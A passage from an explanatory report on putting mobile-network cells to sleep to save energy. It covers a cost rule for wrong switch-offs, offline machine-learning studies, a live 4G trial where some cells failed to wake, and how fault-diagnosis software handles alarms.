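Adding p × E to both sides gives E > p × (E + H), so the cell should sleep only if

p < E ÷ (E + H)

E is small. Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues (2026) studied a European operator's network in *Quantifying the Energy-Saving and QoS Trade-Off in Traffic Offloading* and estimated that a 3.5 GHz 5G cell uses about 133 watt-hours every quarter-hour before it carries any traffic. At €95 per megawatt-hour, that costs 1.3 cents. The harms in this table are invented.

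| Harm of a wrong switch-off (H) | Sleep only if the probability of need is below |
|---|---|
| 1.3 cents, the same as the energy | 50% |
| 12 cents | 10% |
| €1, if 20 people each lose 5 cents' worth of service | 1.3% |
| €10, if 100 people each lose 10 cents' worth | 0.13% |

The last row allows one bad quarter-hour in about 770, or roughly one a month for a cell that sleeps six hours a night.

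The right limit varies by place and hour because H does. A much higher probability of error is acceptable in an empty business park at 2 a.m. than on a street outside a hospital, and a single failed emergency call would outweigh any electricity the cell could save. The rule also understates the harm, because it leaves out the handovers that each switch causes and assumes that the mistake ends after 15 minutes, when it will last longer if the cell does not wake.

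Operators rarely put a price on H. They usually set a limit on errors or speed instead, but any such limit implies a price for H, which they can find by applying the rule in reverse.

### A test on 70 urban cells

Reiss, Camps-Mur and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Guided ML for Energy Savings*, measured the trade-off between the two errors using a month of recorded data from the same operator. They chose 70 urban 5G cells with widely varying opportunities for sleep. The data give the load of each cell, and of the 4G cells beside it, every 15 minutes.

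The team trained a machine-learning program to imitate an ideal strategy based on knowing the load in advance. For each quarter-hour, this strategy calculates the load on the 4G cells in the same sector if they took over the 5G cell's traffic. At 60% load, for example, the 5G cell uses 123 of its 205 downlink blocks. The same traffic would take up 246 blocks on a 4G cell, which reassigns its blocks half as often. The strategy then looks up the average speed that users of each 4G cell have had at the resulting load. The 5G cell may sleep only if they would get at least 15 megabits per second (Mbps).

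These speeds are estimates, since nobody measured them with the cells switched off. The conversion accounts for the size and duration of a block but not for how much data fits into it. 5G antennas can often fit more data into a block than 4G antennas can, and when they do, the 4G cells would be busier than estimated. The records also don't include phones' locations, and the team assumed that 4G signals, which use lower frequencies, reach everywhere the 5G signal does.

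The program itself is a classifier that combines many small decision trees. It reads the current loads and decides whether the 5G cell should be on or off in the next quarter-hour. Reiss and colleagues trained it on two weeks of data, used the third week to tune it, and tested it on the fourth. They also let the operator set a limit on the "outage" rate:

outage rate = quarter-hours when the program had the cell off but the ideal strategy had it on ÷ all quarter-hours when the ideal strategy had it on

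"Outage" here means an estimated 4G speed below 15 Mbps. Users still have a signal, and most could keep watching video. The outage rate is a share of the time when users needed the cell, not of the time it spent asleep.

To meet each limit, the team used the third week's results to choose a weight for the training examples in which the cell had to stay on. With a weight of 3, each of these counts three times as much as an example in which the cell could sleep, so the program learns to keep the cell on in doubtful cases. The team also trained a balanced model, with a weight that made the rates of wrong and missed switch-offs about equal in the third week.

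| Setting | Weight of "stay on" examples | Outage rate in the test week | Estimated shortfall per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10% | 1/4 | 10.5% | 8.3 hours a week |
| Balanced | 1/3 | 9.1% | 7.2 hours a week |
| Limit of 5% | 1 | 5.1% | 4.1 hours a week |
| Limit of 3% | 3 | Within the limit | Up to 2.4 hours a week |

The balanced model achieved 92.6% of the ideal strategy's energy savings. With the 3% limit, the program still achieved about 82%, and the average cell slept for 41.8% of the week. The program slightly exceeded the 10% and 5% limits. Traffic had changed from one week to the next, and Reiss and colleagues conclude that operators would need to retrain such a program regularly.

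The last column is an estimate that does not appear in the study. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same 70 cells, reports that the ideal strategy would let the average cell sleep for 52.7% of the week at 15 Mbps. Users therefore need the average cell for the other 47.3%, or 79.5 hours, and 3% of that is 2.4 hours.

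Under the cost rule, a weight of 3 means a wrong switch-off counts three times as much as a missed one, so H is 3E and the cell should sleep only if the probability of need is below 25%. With the balanced model's weight of 1/3, a wrong switch-off counts only a third as much as a missed one, so a program trained this way should let the cell sleep even when the probability of need is just under 75%. Although the name "balanced" sounds prudent, few operators would knowingly choose that threshold.

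With E at 1.3 cents, a weight of 3 puts the harm to everyone in the cell at about 4 cents per quarter-hour. That may be reasonable for the harm in this test. At the 3% limit, speeds during an outage averaged 1.75 Mbps below the target, leaving more than 13 Mbps. Reiss and colleagues calculate that users rarely got less than 10 Mbps, but these figures are averages, so some users would get less. For a lost signal or a failed call, 4 cents would be much too low.

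The follow-up also provides figures for estimating the cost of a stricter limit. Reiss and colleagues extrapolate the savings to 5,000 cells over a year, again at 15 Mbps. The operator would save €1.04 million with the 10% limit and €0.75 million with the 3% limit. The difference is €58 per cell per year, or about €1.10 a week. If the program just met each limit, the looser one would add roughly 5.6 hours of slow service per cell per week. The operator would save about 20 cents for each extra hour in which a cell's users fall short of the promised speed. This figure is probably too high, because the savings do not account for the extra energy that the 4G cells use when they take over the traffic.

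All of these results come from offline tests, in which the program never controlled a live cell.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The follow-up replaced the decision trees with a small neural network that reads the last two and a half hours of load and estimates the probability that users will need the cell. The cell sleeps if this probability is below a cut-off. This applies the cost rule, except that Reiss and colleagues derive the cut-off from the outage limit rather than from a price. With a 3% limit, the cut-off is 0.14 for a target of 15 Mbps, which implies that H is about six times E. For 25 Mbps it is 0.44, which implies that H is only 1.3 times E. The same 3% limit can therefore imply very different judgements of how much slow service matters, depending on the target speed.

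With a cut-off of 0.5, the network made the right decision 91.3% of the time, averaged over six target speeds. Accuracy counts missed switch-offs and wrong switch-offs equally, even though their costs can differ. A controller with 91% accuracy makes about 60 mistakes in the 672 quarter-hours of a week. These would cost 78 cents in electricity if they were all missed switch-offs, but €60 if they were all wrong switch-offs that each did €1 of harm. Accuracy is even less informative for a cell that users need only 2% of the time, because a program that never turns it on is right 98% of the time but fails every time users need the cell.

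High accuracy did not guarantee that the network met the operator's limits either. Reiss and colleagues found that the network missed these limits in several cases during the test week, although they claim in their conclusion that the method met them.

Studies of forecasting often report accuracy or energy savings but not the error that affects users. The abstract of *Network Energy Saving Techniques Aided by AI/ML in 5G Networks* (Cunha, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a study based on Vodafone data, gives "high predictive accuracy" and potential savings of up to 2.452 gigawatt-hours a year, but no rate of wrong switch-offs. The problem also arises outside radio. In *CENTILE*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), who worked with data from an internet provider and from large computers, warn that two models with the same average error can lead to quite different decisions.

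#### The same error at a different cost

*Goal-oriented probabilistic forecasting for dynamic PRB allocation in 5G networks* (Larumbe-Lizarraga, Pereira and Vaca-Rubio, 2026) is an offline study of real 5G traffic that forecasts the hourly load of individual beams, the narrow directions into which a 5G antenna focuses its signal. It weights a unit of missing capacity (H) nine times as heavily as a unit of unused capacity (E). Under its version of the cost rule, the network should therefore have enough capacity to cover demand 90% of the time, which leaves a shortage risk of E ÷ (E + H), or 10%.

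One study compared a model that predicts a single value with one that predicts a range. The average errors were almost identical, 0.267 for the single value and 0.266 for the middle of the range. But the total cost, on the study's scale, was 0.133 when capacity followed the single value and 0.082 when it followed the 90% level of the range.

The second model had been trained specifically for unequal costs, but this made little difference. A similar model with conventional training had a cost of 0.084 at its 90% level. Nearly all the benefit came from planning for more than the most likely demand.

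This caution would have used more energy. The single-value model would have let equipment sleep for 27.8% of the hours, while the model with the 90% level would not have let it sleep at all. These figures probably exaggerate the lost energy savings, because the study allows sleep only when a beam's planned capacity falls to a tenth of the maximum or less, and does not account for whether another cell could carry the traffic.

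#### Prediction intervals

The cost rule needs a probability, which a single forecast value does not provide. Suppose the capacity cell may sleep when the combined load of two cells is below 70%, and the forecast is 60%. In a quiet suburb, the forecast is usually within 5 points of the actual load, so sleep is safe. Near a concert hall, it is often off by 25 points, so the load could exceed 70% while the cell sleeps. A prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the actual value a stated share of the time, such as 95%, shows this difference.

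The argument that these intervals matter more than accuracy goes back to *Data-Driven Energy Conservation in Cellular Networks* (Premsankar, Piao and colleagues, 2021), a 4G study by researchers at Nokia Bell Labs and several universities. The study first compared forecasting methods on 11 pairs of cells and found that choosing a more sophisticated method would have made little difference. The best method, a statistical program called Prophet, had an average error of 8.2 points, compared with 8.4 for a plain average of past values and 9.1 to 9.4 for three neural networks.

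They then simulated 32 days of cell sleep on 80 pairs, each with one coverage cell and one capacity cell. One controller let the capacity cell sleep when Prophet's central forecast for the pair was below 70% load. A more cautious controller required the top of the 95% interval to be below 70%. If the interval is accurate, demand exceeds its top only about 2.5% of the time, which corresponds to H being 39 times E under the cost rule.

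In the busier pairs, the cautious controller moved 10 to 29 phones a day from one cell to another, while the controller using the central forecast moved 19 to 48. The cautious controller also overloaded the coverage cell less often. Even a controller with perfect knowledge of the next day's load moved 27 to 67 phones a day, because it put a cell to sleep whenever it was safe to do so.

Caution was less useful in quiet pairs, which had few phones to disturb. A simple threshold rule with no forecast saved 1.56 kilowatt-hours a day in those pairs, compared with 1.37 for the cautious controller. Premsankar and colleagues therefore recommend the interval for busier pairs and the threshold rule for quiet ones. In their simulation, the combination saved an average of 10.24% of the base station's energy. The simulation measured load and handovers rather than speed, and it reconstructed second-by-second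 traffic from 15-minute averages, so short overloads in a real network might look different.

### Crowds and disasters

A prediction interval estimates the likely size of a forecast's errors from past data. If those data contain no concert, the interval can be too narrow on the night of one, and the controller will act on a wrong forecast as if it were reliable. Premsankar and colleagues trained their forecasts on the previous seven days, which is long enough to capture the difference between Tuesday and Sunday but too short to capture the pattern of a monthly football match.

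Crowds need a separate forecast because their traffic adds to the usual pattern. *Interpretable Nonroutine Network Traffic Prediction with a Case Study* (2024) models traffic during football matches as the sum of residents' normal use and the extra use of visitors who stay only for the match. A controller that forecasts only normal use would miss the visitors' traffic.

*Uncovering Issues in the Radio Access Network by Looking at the Neighbors* (2025) examined 204 cells around a stadium with more than 80,000 seats and found that load shifted markedly among them during a popular match. The fault detector being tested, which compares each cell with its neighbours, correctly treated the surge as crowd traffic rather than a fault, but only after the crowd had arrived. A controller that has to wake cells beforehand needs information from outside the network's own load records.

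Vesselinova and Ilmonen (2026), in *Cellular Predictions on the Move*, improved load forecasts for highway cells by around 60% by adding data on how many people were nearby and how they were moving. However, a crowd in a city centre is harder to track than cars on a highway, which follow a known route.

#### Deutsche Telekom's event scanner

Deutsche Telekom uses the RAN Guardian Agent in its German network to anticipate crowds. According to the company, the system consists of several AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks. One searches online directories and social media for public events, estimates their size and location, and checks the information. Another compares the expected traffic with the capacity of nearby antennas and monitors the antennas during the event. If the antennas become overloaded, a third agent reallocates capacity or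 changes settings, and records what it did.

*Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) gives company figures for the February Carnival season. The system identified about 130 events and parades, each expected to draw over 10,000 people. It checked the 611 sites that served them and monitored most of those sites live. Five sites reached peak load, and the system adjusted them during the event.

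Deutsche Telekom presents the system as a tool for high load and does not describe it as controlling cell sleep. An energy-saving controller could still use the system's list of events to decide which cells to keep on. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on H, the harm a wrong switch-off does per quarter-hour. If only the five sites with peak loads needed the extra capacity, the probability of need was 5 in 611, or 0.8%. By the cost rule, it would then be worth keeping a capacity cell on at every site if H exceeded about €1.50. A few dozen frustrated visitors would be enough to exceed that threshold. The true threshold is probably lower, since a site can need its capacity cells long before it reaches peak load.

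The system can find only events that someone has announced. A spontaneous celebration or a motorway diversion may not appear online until the crowd has gathered, and a popular post can make a small event look large. The company has not published how many events the system missed, how many it predicted that never happened, or how far off its attendance estimates were. The company also does not say what would have happened at the five sites without the adjustments.

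#### Disasters

Operators cannot put a flood or an earthquake on an event list in advance. Demand rises within minutes as everyone in the area calls or messages at once, and the same event may cut the power or the fibre link to neighbouring cells. The network put the capacity cell to sleep on the assumption that the coverage cell would be working and have room for the traffic, and a disaster can make both parts of that assumption wrong.

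The cost rule is of little use here because H is enormous and p is too small for any model to estimate from a few weeks of traffic. A controller that relied on a forecast would treat the absence of disasters in its data as evidence that none will occur. A fixed instruction to wake every cell in a region when the authorities issue a warning needs no forecast, but it helps only if a warning comes and the cells respond.

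### When habits change

Phone use also changes in lasting ways when a new office opens, an operator sells cheaper 5G plans, or a road closes for a year. Engineers use the term "drift" for the resulting gap between training data and current traffic. Drift is common. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) cites a study that confirmed it across several hundred 4G base stations.

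Drift can make forecasts wrong and their prediction intervals too narrow. In the 5G study by Larumbe-Lizarraga and colleagues, one model's 90% interval contained the actual load 90.3% of the time in the week after training, but only 82.0% of the time five weeks later without retraining. Another model's interval fell from 82.0% to 71.8%. An operator that relied on the second model's stated 90% would by then have faced nearly three times the expected risk of the load falling outside the interval. Models that assume possible loads follow a bell curve stayed near 90%.

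The direction of the error matters too. In the same study, a model that predicts a single value began to overestimate demand, and the share of hours in which equipment could sleep fell from 27.8% to 1.0%. This wastes energy but harms nobody. Underestimating demand is dangerous, and it is the more likely error in a growing 5G network because a model trained on last year's traffic will predict too little for this year.

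More training data does not always make forecasts more accurate. During the first COVID-19 outbreak, *Forecasting Busy-Hour Downlink Traffic in Cellular Networks* (2022) found that every method it tested became less accurate as the training period grew, because the older data described habits that people had given up. The study recommends updating often and discarding old patterns. Recent data is best for everyday traffic, but operators need a separate record of rare events, because a model trained only on the past month has no data from last summer's festival.

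Network-wide averages can hide drift. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) points out that drift may affect only a few cells or one commuter route while the network as a whole looks stable. The study proposes correcting each new forecast according to the model's recent errors, much as a thermostat responds to the gap between actual and desired temperature. This takes less computation than retraining, but the correction can start only after the model has made some errors.

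The survey *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) describes a 3GPP specification under which a drop in a model's performance can automatically trigger retraining. If the trigger is average error, it has the weakness described above. An operator concerned about wrong switch-offs would have to monitor them directly in each cell.

### Demand that a sleeping cell cannot record

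Cell sleep also corrupts the data that forecasts depend on. A cell that is off carries no traffic, so its counters record zero. A model trained on those counters predicts no demand for the cell at night and recommends more sleep. The forecast then appears correct because the cell again records zero.

Premsankar and colleagues avoid this by forecasting the combined load of the capacity cell and the coverage cell. When one sleeps, its traffic moves to the other, so the total still reflects demand. Traffic is harder to follow when several cells overlap. López-Pérez and colleagues found that switching off carriers redistributes load across the network. Their simulation of these shifts estimated average cell load with 58% less error than a benchmark method.

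Even the combined load misses some demand. If the coverage cell is full, its counters show 100% whether ten more people wanted to use it or a thousand. The load also leaves out demand from people who give up on a slow video, walk to a café with Wi-Fi or lose the signal. As service gets worse, more demand goes missing from the data, so a model retrained on that data will underestimate how much capacity people need.

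The recordings Reiss and colleagues used for their ideal strategy contained some of this distortion, because the operator occasionally switched off 4G carriers at night. But the 5G cells stayed on during the recording, so the team could compare each proposed switch-off with the traffic the cell had carried. An operator loses that comparison once it puts the program in control. It can recover part of the comparison by leaving a few randomly chosen cells on every night, at a cost of about 5 cents per cell per hour, and checking how many of them the program would have been wrong to switch off.

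## Switch-offs that went wrong in live networks

Even when the traffic forecast is correct, switching off a cell can harm service if the cell does not wake when the network needs it, its phones cannot find another cell, or the cells that stay on do not reach everyone. Operators rarely publish how often these failures happen. The most detailed public account comes from a trial that an unnamed Western European operator, with over 40 million connected devices, ran in February and March 2023. Martínez-Durive, Suáres-Varela and colleagues, from the research institute IMDEA Networks and Telefónica's research arm, presented the results at the INFOCOM conference in *An Evaluation of RAN Sustainability Strategies in Production Networks* (2025). *Final Energy Measurements* (Omaña Iglesias and Zanella, 2025), a project report, describes the trial's method and one of its faults.

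### Five fixed rules on a live 4G network

The operator tested five threshold rules for a week each, in a dense region of 189 square kilometres and a sparse one of 4,987. Only 4G capacity cells could sleep. The published densities suggest roughly 240 of these in the dense region and 290 in the sparse one. Coverage cells stayed on, and the test did not include 2G, 3G or 5G equipment.

The software averaged the PRB load of all cells covering the same area on different bands. It put a cell to sleep after the average stayed below one limit for ten minutes, and was supposed to wake it after the average stayed above a higher limit for five minutes.

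| Rule | Active hours | Sleep below | Wake above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-loose | 23:00–06:00 | 5% | 10% |
| Night-strict | 23:00–06:00 | 10% | 20% |
| Full-loose | All day | 5% | 10% |
| Full-moderate | All day | 7% | 12% |
| Full-strict | All day | 10% | 15% |

A "strict" rule here is strict about saving energy, so it lets cells sleep at higher loads. An engineer fixed all the limits in advance, and none of the rules used machine learning.

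In the dense region, cells slept an average of 40.6% of the time under Full-loose and 51.5% under Full-strict, or about 10 and 12 hours a day. Omaña Iglesias and Zanella estimate that Full-strict saved 34.5% of the energy there and 30.2% in the sparse region. They used a power model to compare each region with a hypothetical network in which no cell slept. They assumed that a sleeping radio uses no power, but Masoudi and colleagues put the reduction at up to 90%, so the real savings were probably somewhat smaller.

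During the day, the median cell in the dense region saved about the same under all three all-day rules, but for the quarter of cells that saved the most, savings rose from 15.8% under Full-loose to 42.7% under Full-strict. Martínez-Durive and colleagues conclude that a single pair of limits is too cautious for some cells and disruptive for others.

### What happened to users' speeds

When a capacity cell went to sleep, the team used the core network's signalling records, which log every handover to the millisecond, to find the "fallback" cells that took over its users. It examined the 30 minutes before and after each switch-off and checked each fallback cell for two warning signs. The first was an average user speed below 8 Mbps, about half the target in the offline tests by Reiss and colleagues. The second was activity in more than 45% of the cell's transmission intervals, a level exceeded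 in only a quarter of the trial's measurements.

| Class | Fallback cell before the switch-off | Fallback cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Not both slow and busy | Slow and busy |
| Saturate | Slow and busy | Slow and busy |
| Recovery | Slow and busy | No longer both |
| Normal | Acceptable speed | Acceptable speed |

All five rules produced all four outcomes. The share of fallback cells in the Critical and Saturate classes was not noticeably higher under the more aggressive rules. This is encouraging, but those rules could still do more harm in total, because putting cells to sleep more often also produces more fallback cells.

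The classes measure congestion better than they measure other kinds of bad service. If a switch-off forces three people onto a distant cell with a weak signal, their downloads may be very slow, but the Critical class excludes them because the cell is not busy. A fallback cell that drops from 7 to 2 Mbps counts as Saturate, the same as one that stays at 7. The analysis also used hourly averages, which can hide ten bad minutes. Each fallback cell is compared only with its own earlier state, so some of the Critical cases may have come from traffic that was rising anyway.

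Omaña Iglesias and Zanella see a clear limit to how much energy fixed rules can save without users noticing. But Martínez-Durive and colleagues also found that far more cells stayed on than demand required. Both findings can be true if the cells that could safely sleep longer are in different places from those whose sleep slows users' connections. The operator would then gain more from setting limits cell by cell than from raising or lowering every limit together.

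### Cells that did not wake

Night-loose and Full-loose use the same limits, but Full-loose can put cells to sleep during an extra 17 hours a day, so it should have put at least as many to sleep. Instead, slightly more capacity cells slept at least once under Night-loose. When the researchers asked the operator's engineers why, they traced it to a fault in the night-time system. Some cells were "not properly waking up", even when the load had passed the limit.

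The explanation is incomplete. A cell that stays asleep too long has already been counted once, so its failure to wake should not by itself raise the count. Omaña Iglesias and Zanella do not explain how the failure leads to a higher count. They also do not report how many cells stuck, for how long, or how many people had slow service as a result. The trial is good evidence that the failure happens in a commercial network, but it does not show how often.

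The difficulty of detecting the fault is at least as worrying as the fault itself. Average sleep time still followed the expected pattern, so a manager checking that figure would have seen nothing wrong. Researchers found the stuck cells because they noticed an odd difference between two weeks of a trial, and in ordinary operation they would have had no second week to compare.

An operator could look for the fault directly by comparing two records it already keeps, the load on the active cells and the state of the sleeping capacity cell. If the load has been above the wake limit for two consecutive 15-minute periods and the capacity cell is still off, something has failed. This check needs no machine learning, but the monitoring software needs the limit that applies to each cell at that hour, which is harder to provide when a program keeps changing the limits.

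#### Why a learned controller has the same weakness

Replacing the fixed limits with a learned policy would not have woken the stuck cells, because the policy only decides when a cell should be on. Other software and hardware have to carry out the decision.

*Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ericsson's research division, describes a controller that uses a world model, a program trained on past data to predict how the network's KPIs will respond to each possible action. Every hour, the controller compares sequences of future actions, picks the one that allows the most sleep without too great a risk of low speeds, and carries out only the first step of that sequence.

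The controller switches a capacity cell indirectly, by setting the cell's sleep and wake limits. It sets both limits to zero to keep the cell on, and close to their maximum to let it sleep. Rule-based software in the base station applies the limits within seconds and wakes the cell if the load on the coverage cell passes the wake limit. Bouton and colleagues rely on this rule to handle surprises between the hourly decisions. If the rule fails, as it did in the 2023 trial, the learned controller loses its protection against a bad forecast.

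The study's tests do not cover this failure. The simulator leaves out the fast wake-ups and assumes that a sleeping cell stays off until the next hourly decision. That assumption is cautious for that hour, and the study counts any resulting shortfall in speed against the controller. But a simulated cell always switches back on when the controller orders it to. A real cell that failed to respond would stay off for hours, and the records would pair an "on" command with zero traffic. A model trained on many such records could learn that switching the cell on has little benefit.

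### Entel Peru's penalised cells

The trial's researchers looked mainly at congestion. Entel Peru's submission to TM Forum contains live evidence of a different kind of damage, in a log that its energy-saving system produced at the end of December 2025. The system had generated new energy-saving settings shortly before 1 a.m. on 30 December. When it tried to deliver them the next morning, about 29 hours later, it rejected the settings in the log because the cells concerned were "under KPI penalty". The 16 entries give these reasons:

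| What had deteriorated | Entries |
|---|---|
| Signal quality and coverage | 6 |
| Download speed only | 4 |
| Coverage only | 3 |
| Signal quality only | 2 |
| Download speed and signal quality | 1 |

Signal quality is measured by the share of phone reports with a channel quality indicator between 0 and 6, the poor end of a scale that runs to 15. These phones receive data slowly because the base station has to use sturdier encoding that carries fewer bits. Coverage is measured by the share of reports that show a weak signal.

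Eleven of the 16 log entries mention only signal quality, coverage or both. The daily score that adjusts the sleep limits includes neither, so the system caught these cells through its separate monitoring, which worked as a safeguard. Entel Peru attributes the decline in signal quality to carrier shutdown, so its own software's log also links energy saving to poorer radio conditions for customers.

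The software makes that connection by timing. If an indicator fell during the hours when an energy-saving feature was active the day before, the software lists the feature as a possible cause, along with alternatives such as a faulty transmission link. But cells mostly enter sleep mode at night, when more people are indoors, where signals are weaker, and when engineers schedule maintenance. A match in timing is therefore a reason to investigate the feature, but is far from proving that it caused the drop.

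Moving phones between cells can also worsen a cell's figures without harming anyone. In an invented example, a coverage cell receives 1,000 reports, of which 10% show a weak signal, and a capacity cell receives 500, of which 20% do. The capacity cell goes to sleep and its phones move to the coverage cell. Even if every phone's signal stays just as strong, the coverage cell now has 200 weak reports out of 1,500, so its share of weak reports rises by a third, from 10% to 13.3%.

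#### The missing denominator

Entel Peru does not state how many cells the system controlled that night. Sixteen penalised cells would be a serious problem out of 200 but a very good result out of 20,000. The entries also do not identify the cells, so some may refer to the same one.

Even the total would not be enough, because some cells fail such a test by chance. Entel Peru describes a check that counts an indicator as bad when it falls more than two standard deviations below its average for the past week. If the penalty works the same way and daily values follow a bell curve, about 23 in every 1,000 healthy cells will fail on any one indicator on any given day. It would be more useful to compare the penalty rate in cells that use energy saving with the rate in similar cells that do not. The log also leaves out how far each indicator fell, how long it stayed low and how many customers were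 in the cell.

### What other operators have reported

Few failed switch-offs in live networks are publicly documented, and most reports describe plans or successes. South China Morning Post's *5G towers are consuming a lot of energy* covers a China Unicom branch in the city of Luoyang that decided to put some 5G base stations to sleep from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. Those hours include the late evening and the start of the morning commute, so the plan understandably worried users, but their worry doesn't show that service was lost.

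In London, Vodafone UK and Ericsson announced successful tests of sleep modes on 4G and 5G sites. Total Telecom's *Vodafone and Ericsson cut 5G energy bill by a third* reports their claim that one mode cuts a 5G radio unit's power use by up to 70%. *Green Future Networks* (2024), from the operators' association NGMN Alliance, cites trials of an indoor system that saved 20% by switching off the amplifier of any radio unit with no connected user. Companies have good reasons to announce results like these and few reasons to announce that some cells failed to switch back on, so the scarcity of reported failures is weak evidence that failures are rare.

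### Side effects of a switch that works

Even when every command succeeds, switching equipment off and on has physical effects that a traffic forecast leaves out.

#### Delay

The hardware accounts for only part of the delay in waking. A radio needs 10 to 50 milliseconds or more to wake from the deepest sleep state that Masoudi and colleagues describe. A base station that has shut down completely takes longer because it has to start its software and synchronise with the network. *HyCell* (2015) measured 52 milliseconds to shut a base station down and 8.4 seconds to bring it back, in a laboratory set-up built from ordinary computers.

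The waiting time that engineers add to prevent flapping can be much longer. In the 2023 trial it was five minutes. The effect of the wait depends on how full the coverage cell is when the wait begins. If a crowd adds 20 percentage points of load a minute and the capacity cell returns five minutes after the load passes the wake limit, the crowd will have added another 100 points by then.

| Wake limit | Coverage cell is full after | Time without spare capacity |
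|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 60% | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 15 seconds | 4 minutes 45 seconds |

The low limits in the trial therefore protected users a good deal from the delay. Setting the wake limit close to its maximum, as Bouton and colleagues' controller does during sleep, removes nearly all of that protection, so the base station has to react within seconds.

#### Weaker signals at the edge

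Antenna muting leaves the cell on but weakens it, and Masoudi and colleagues warn that phones at the cell's edge suffer most. In a 64-branch radio, each branch has its own amplifier, and their signals add up in the direction of the phone. Muting half the branches halves both the transmitted power and the gain from focusing it. By a simplified calculation, the phone then receives a quarter of the previous power, unless the remaining amplifiers can compensate.

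The highest possible data rate in a given bandwidth is proportional to

log₂(1 + S)

where S is the ratio of the signal to noise and interference. Near the mast, S might be 1,000. Cutting it to 250 lowers the rate from 9.97 to 7.97, a loss of 20%. At the edge, S might be 1. Cutting it to 0.25 lowers the rate from 1 to 0.32, a loss of 68%. If most users are near the mast, the cell's average speed falls only modestly while the people at the edge lose two thirds of theirs.

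Cell sleep can have a similar effect because it moves phones to cells with weaker signals. *Digital-Twin assisted Network Energy Optimization during Low Traffic Hours* (2025) models switch-offs that must leave every place with some coverage, but phones still end up with weaker connections and fewer other cells to turn to. The study leaves it to future work to find the right balance between saving energy and keeping those alternatives. It also finds that an idle phone with fewer cells to search for can spend up to three times less time searching, which saves battery.

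#### Bursts of handovers

The cell that takes over a sleeping cell's phones can process only a limited number of handovers at once, so if too many phones arrive together, some connections may drop and have to start again. Masoudi and colleagues want the software to steer traffic away gradually before the shutdown. They list shutdown without such steering among the combinations a network should rule out by design.

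The base station has no open connection to idle phones, so it cannot direct them to another cell before a switch-off. The phones must detect the loss of signal and search for another, and a call that comes in during those seconds may not reach them.

The records from the 2023 trial could have helped answer this, since they contain every handover. Omaña Iglesias and Zanella use them to trace where phones went, but don't report how many handovers failed.

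#### Hardware wear

Sleep affects the life of the equipment in two opposite ways. *Modeling the Impact of Power State Transitions on the Lifetime of Cellular Networks* (2015) proposes a model in which lower power use lengthens a base station's life and each change of power state shortens it. Cooler electronics age more slowly, but repeated heating and cooling strains them. A simple version of this trade-off is

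relative failure rate = 1 − (a × share of time asleep) + (b × on-off cycles per day)

where 1 is the rate for equipment that never sleeps. Take invented values of 0.5 for a and 0.02 for b, and a cell that sleeps 40% of the time. With one cycle a day, the failure rate is 0.82, so sleep helps the equipment last. With ten cycles it is 1, and the benefit has gone. With 20 it is 1.2.

The waiting times in the 2023 trial set a minimum of 15 minutes for a full cycle, which would still allow up to 96 cycles a day. The values of a and b depend on the radio's materials and design, and a trial that runs each rule for one week is far too short to measure them. An operator that counts only the electricity saved may not notice the cost of wear until years later, when it pays for replacement parts.

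### When the coverage cell fails

While capacity cells sleep, the coverage cell is often the only one at the site serving that direction, and it also has to wake the others. *HAPS as a Hypercell* (2026) studies a network in which a base station on a high-altitude aircraft or balloon can take over as the coverage cell. If several capacity cells are asleep, the coverage cell sends the first wake-up signal to the one that served the most phones before shutdown.

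If the coverage cell breaks down, it cannot send the signal that wakes the capacity cell. Users who can receive a neighbouring site move to it, and the rest lose service, while a working capacity cell on the same mast stays in sleep mode. There seems to be no published account of this in a live network, but it follows directly from the rule.

Moving the decision to the central management system does not automatically solve the problem. A coverage cell that has stopped serving phones may report zero load, which is below every wake limit, so a threshold rule cannot distinguish it from a working cell with no traffic.

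Engineers can guard against this with another fixed rule, which wakes every capacity cell in the sector as soon as the coverage cell raises an alarm or its counters stop arriving. The rule fails if the coverage cell has a silent fault and keeps sending counters full of zeros.

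## How software diagnoses faults, and how it gets them wrong

To repair a fault, software has to notice it, work out the cause, choose a remedy and check the result. A mistake at any step can leave users without service or cut off people who had it.

In this invented example, a laser is wearing out in an optical module, the part that sends data as light along the fibre between a base station's processing unit and its radio. About four times a day, at random, the link fails for three minutes and the cell goes off the air. Calls drop, and phones move to neighbouring cells, which become busier. To fix the fault, a technician has to replace the module.

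### Collecting and filtering alarms

The management system gathers alarms, performance counters and configuration data such as antenna angles. One broken link can set off dozens of alarms, because the processing unit, the radio and every cell on that radio each raise their own. Software therefore filters the alarms, groups those that probably share a cause, and opens one ticket, a record of the job for engineers.

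The Philippine operator Globe described its filter to TM Forum for the 2025 assessment of its fault management. The filter uses three fixed rules:

- A model of how the equipment connects picks out the primary alarm and attaches the alarms that follow from it.
- Alarms that clear within five minutes go no further.
- An alarm that keeps coming and going produces a single ticket after three confirmed occurrences.

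In the example, every alarm clears after three minutes. If the five-minute rule acts first, it removes them all, and no ticket opens even though the cell loses 12 minutes of service a day. If the alarms reach the third rule, a ticket opens at the third failure, typically about 12 hours after the first. Globe's wording suggests that short alarms never enter the program that applies the other rules, but it doesn't make the order clear.

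Filtering also saves money. In *Automated Fault Detection in 5G Core Networks Using Large Language Models*, Hatami, Majlesara and colleagues (2025) ran a small 5G network in a laboratory. Its base station wrote more than 2,500 log lines in four minutes, and they gave a language model only the lines that the base station's software highlights in colour. However, such a filter may remove a line that contains a clue to the fault.

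### Silent cell faults

No filter setting helps if the cell raises no alarm. This can happen when the process that answers connection requests hangs but the process that reports the cell's health keeps running. The cell keeps broadcasting, so idle phones nearby still select it for its strong signal, and their calls then fail. A cell that had lost power would do less harm in this respect, because phones would look for another one.

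Software can search the counters for such a cell. If a cell normally receives μ connection requests in a given period, and the requests arrive independently, a healthy cell will record none at all with probability

e^(−μ)

A detector that accepts a 0.1% chance of error has to wait until μ reaches about 6.9. The traffic figures below are invented.

| Cell | Usual requests per 15 minutes | Wait before silence is suspicious |
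|---|---|---|
| Busy street | 40 | 15 minutes |
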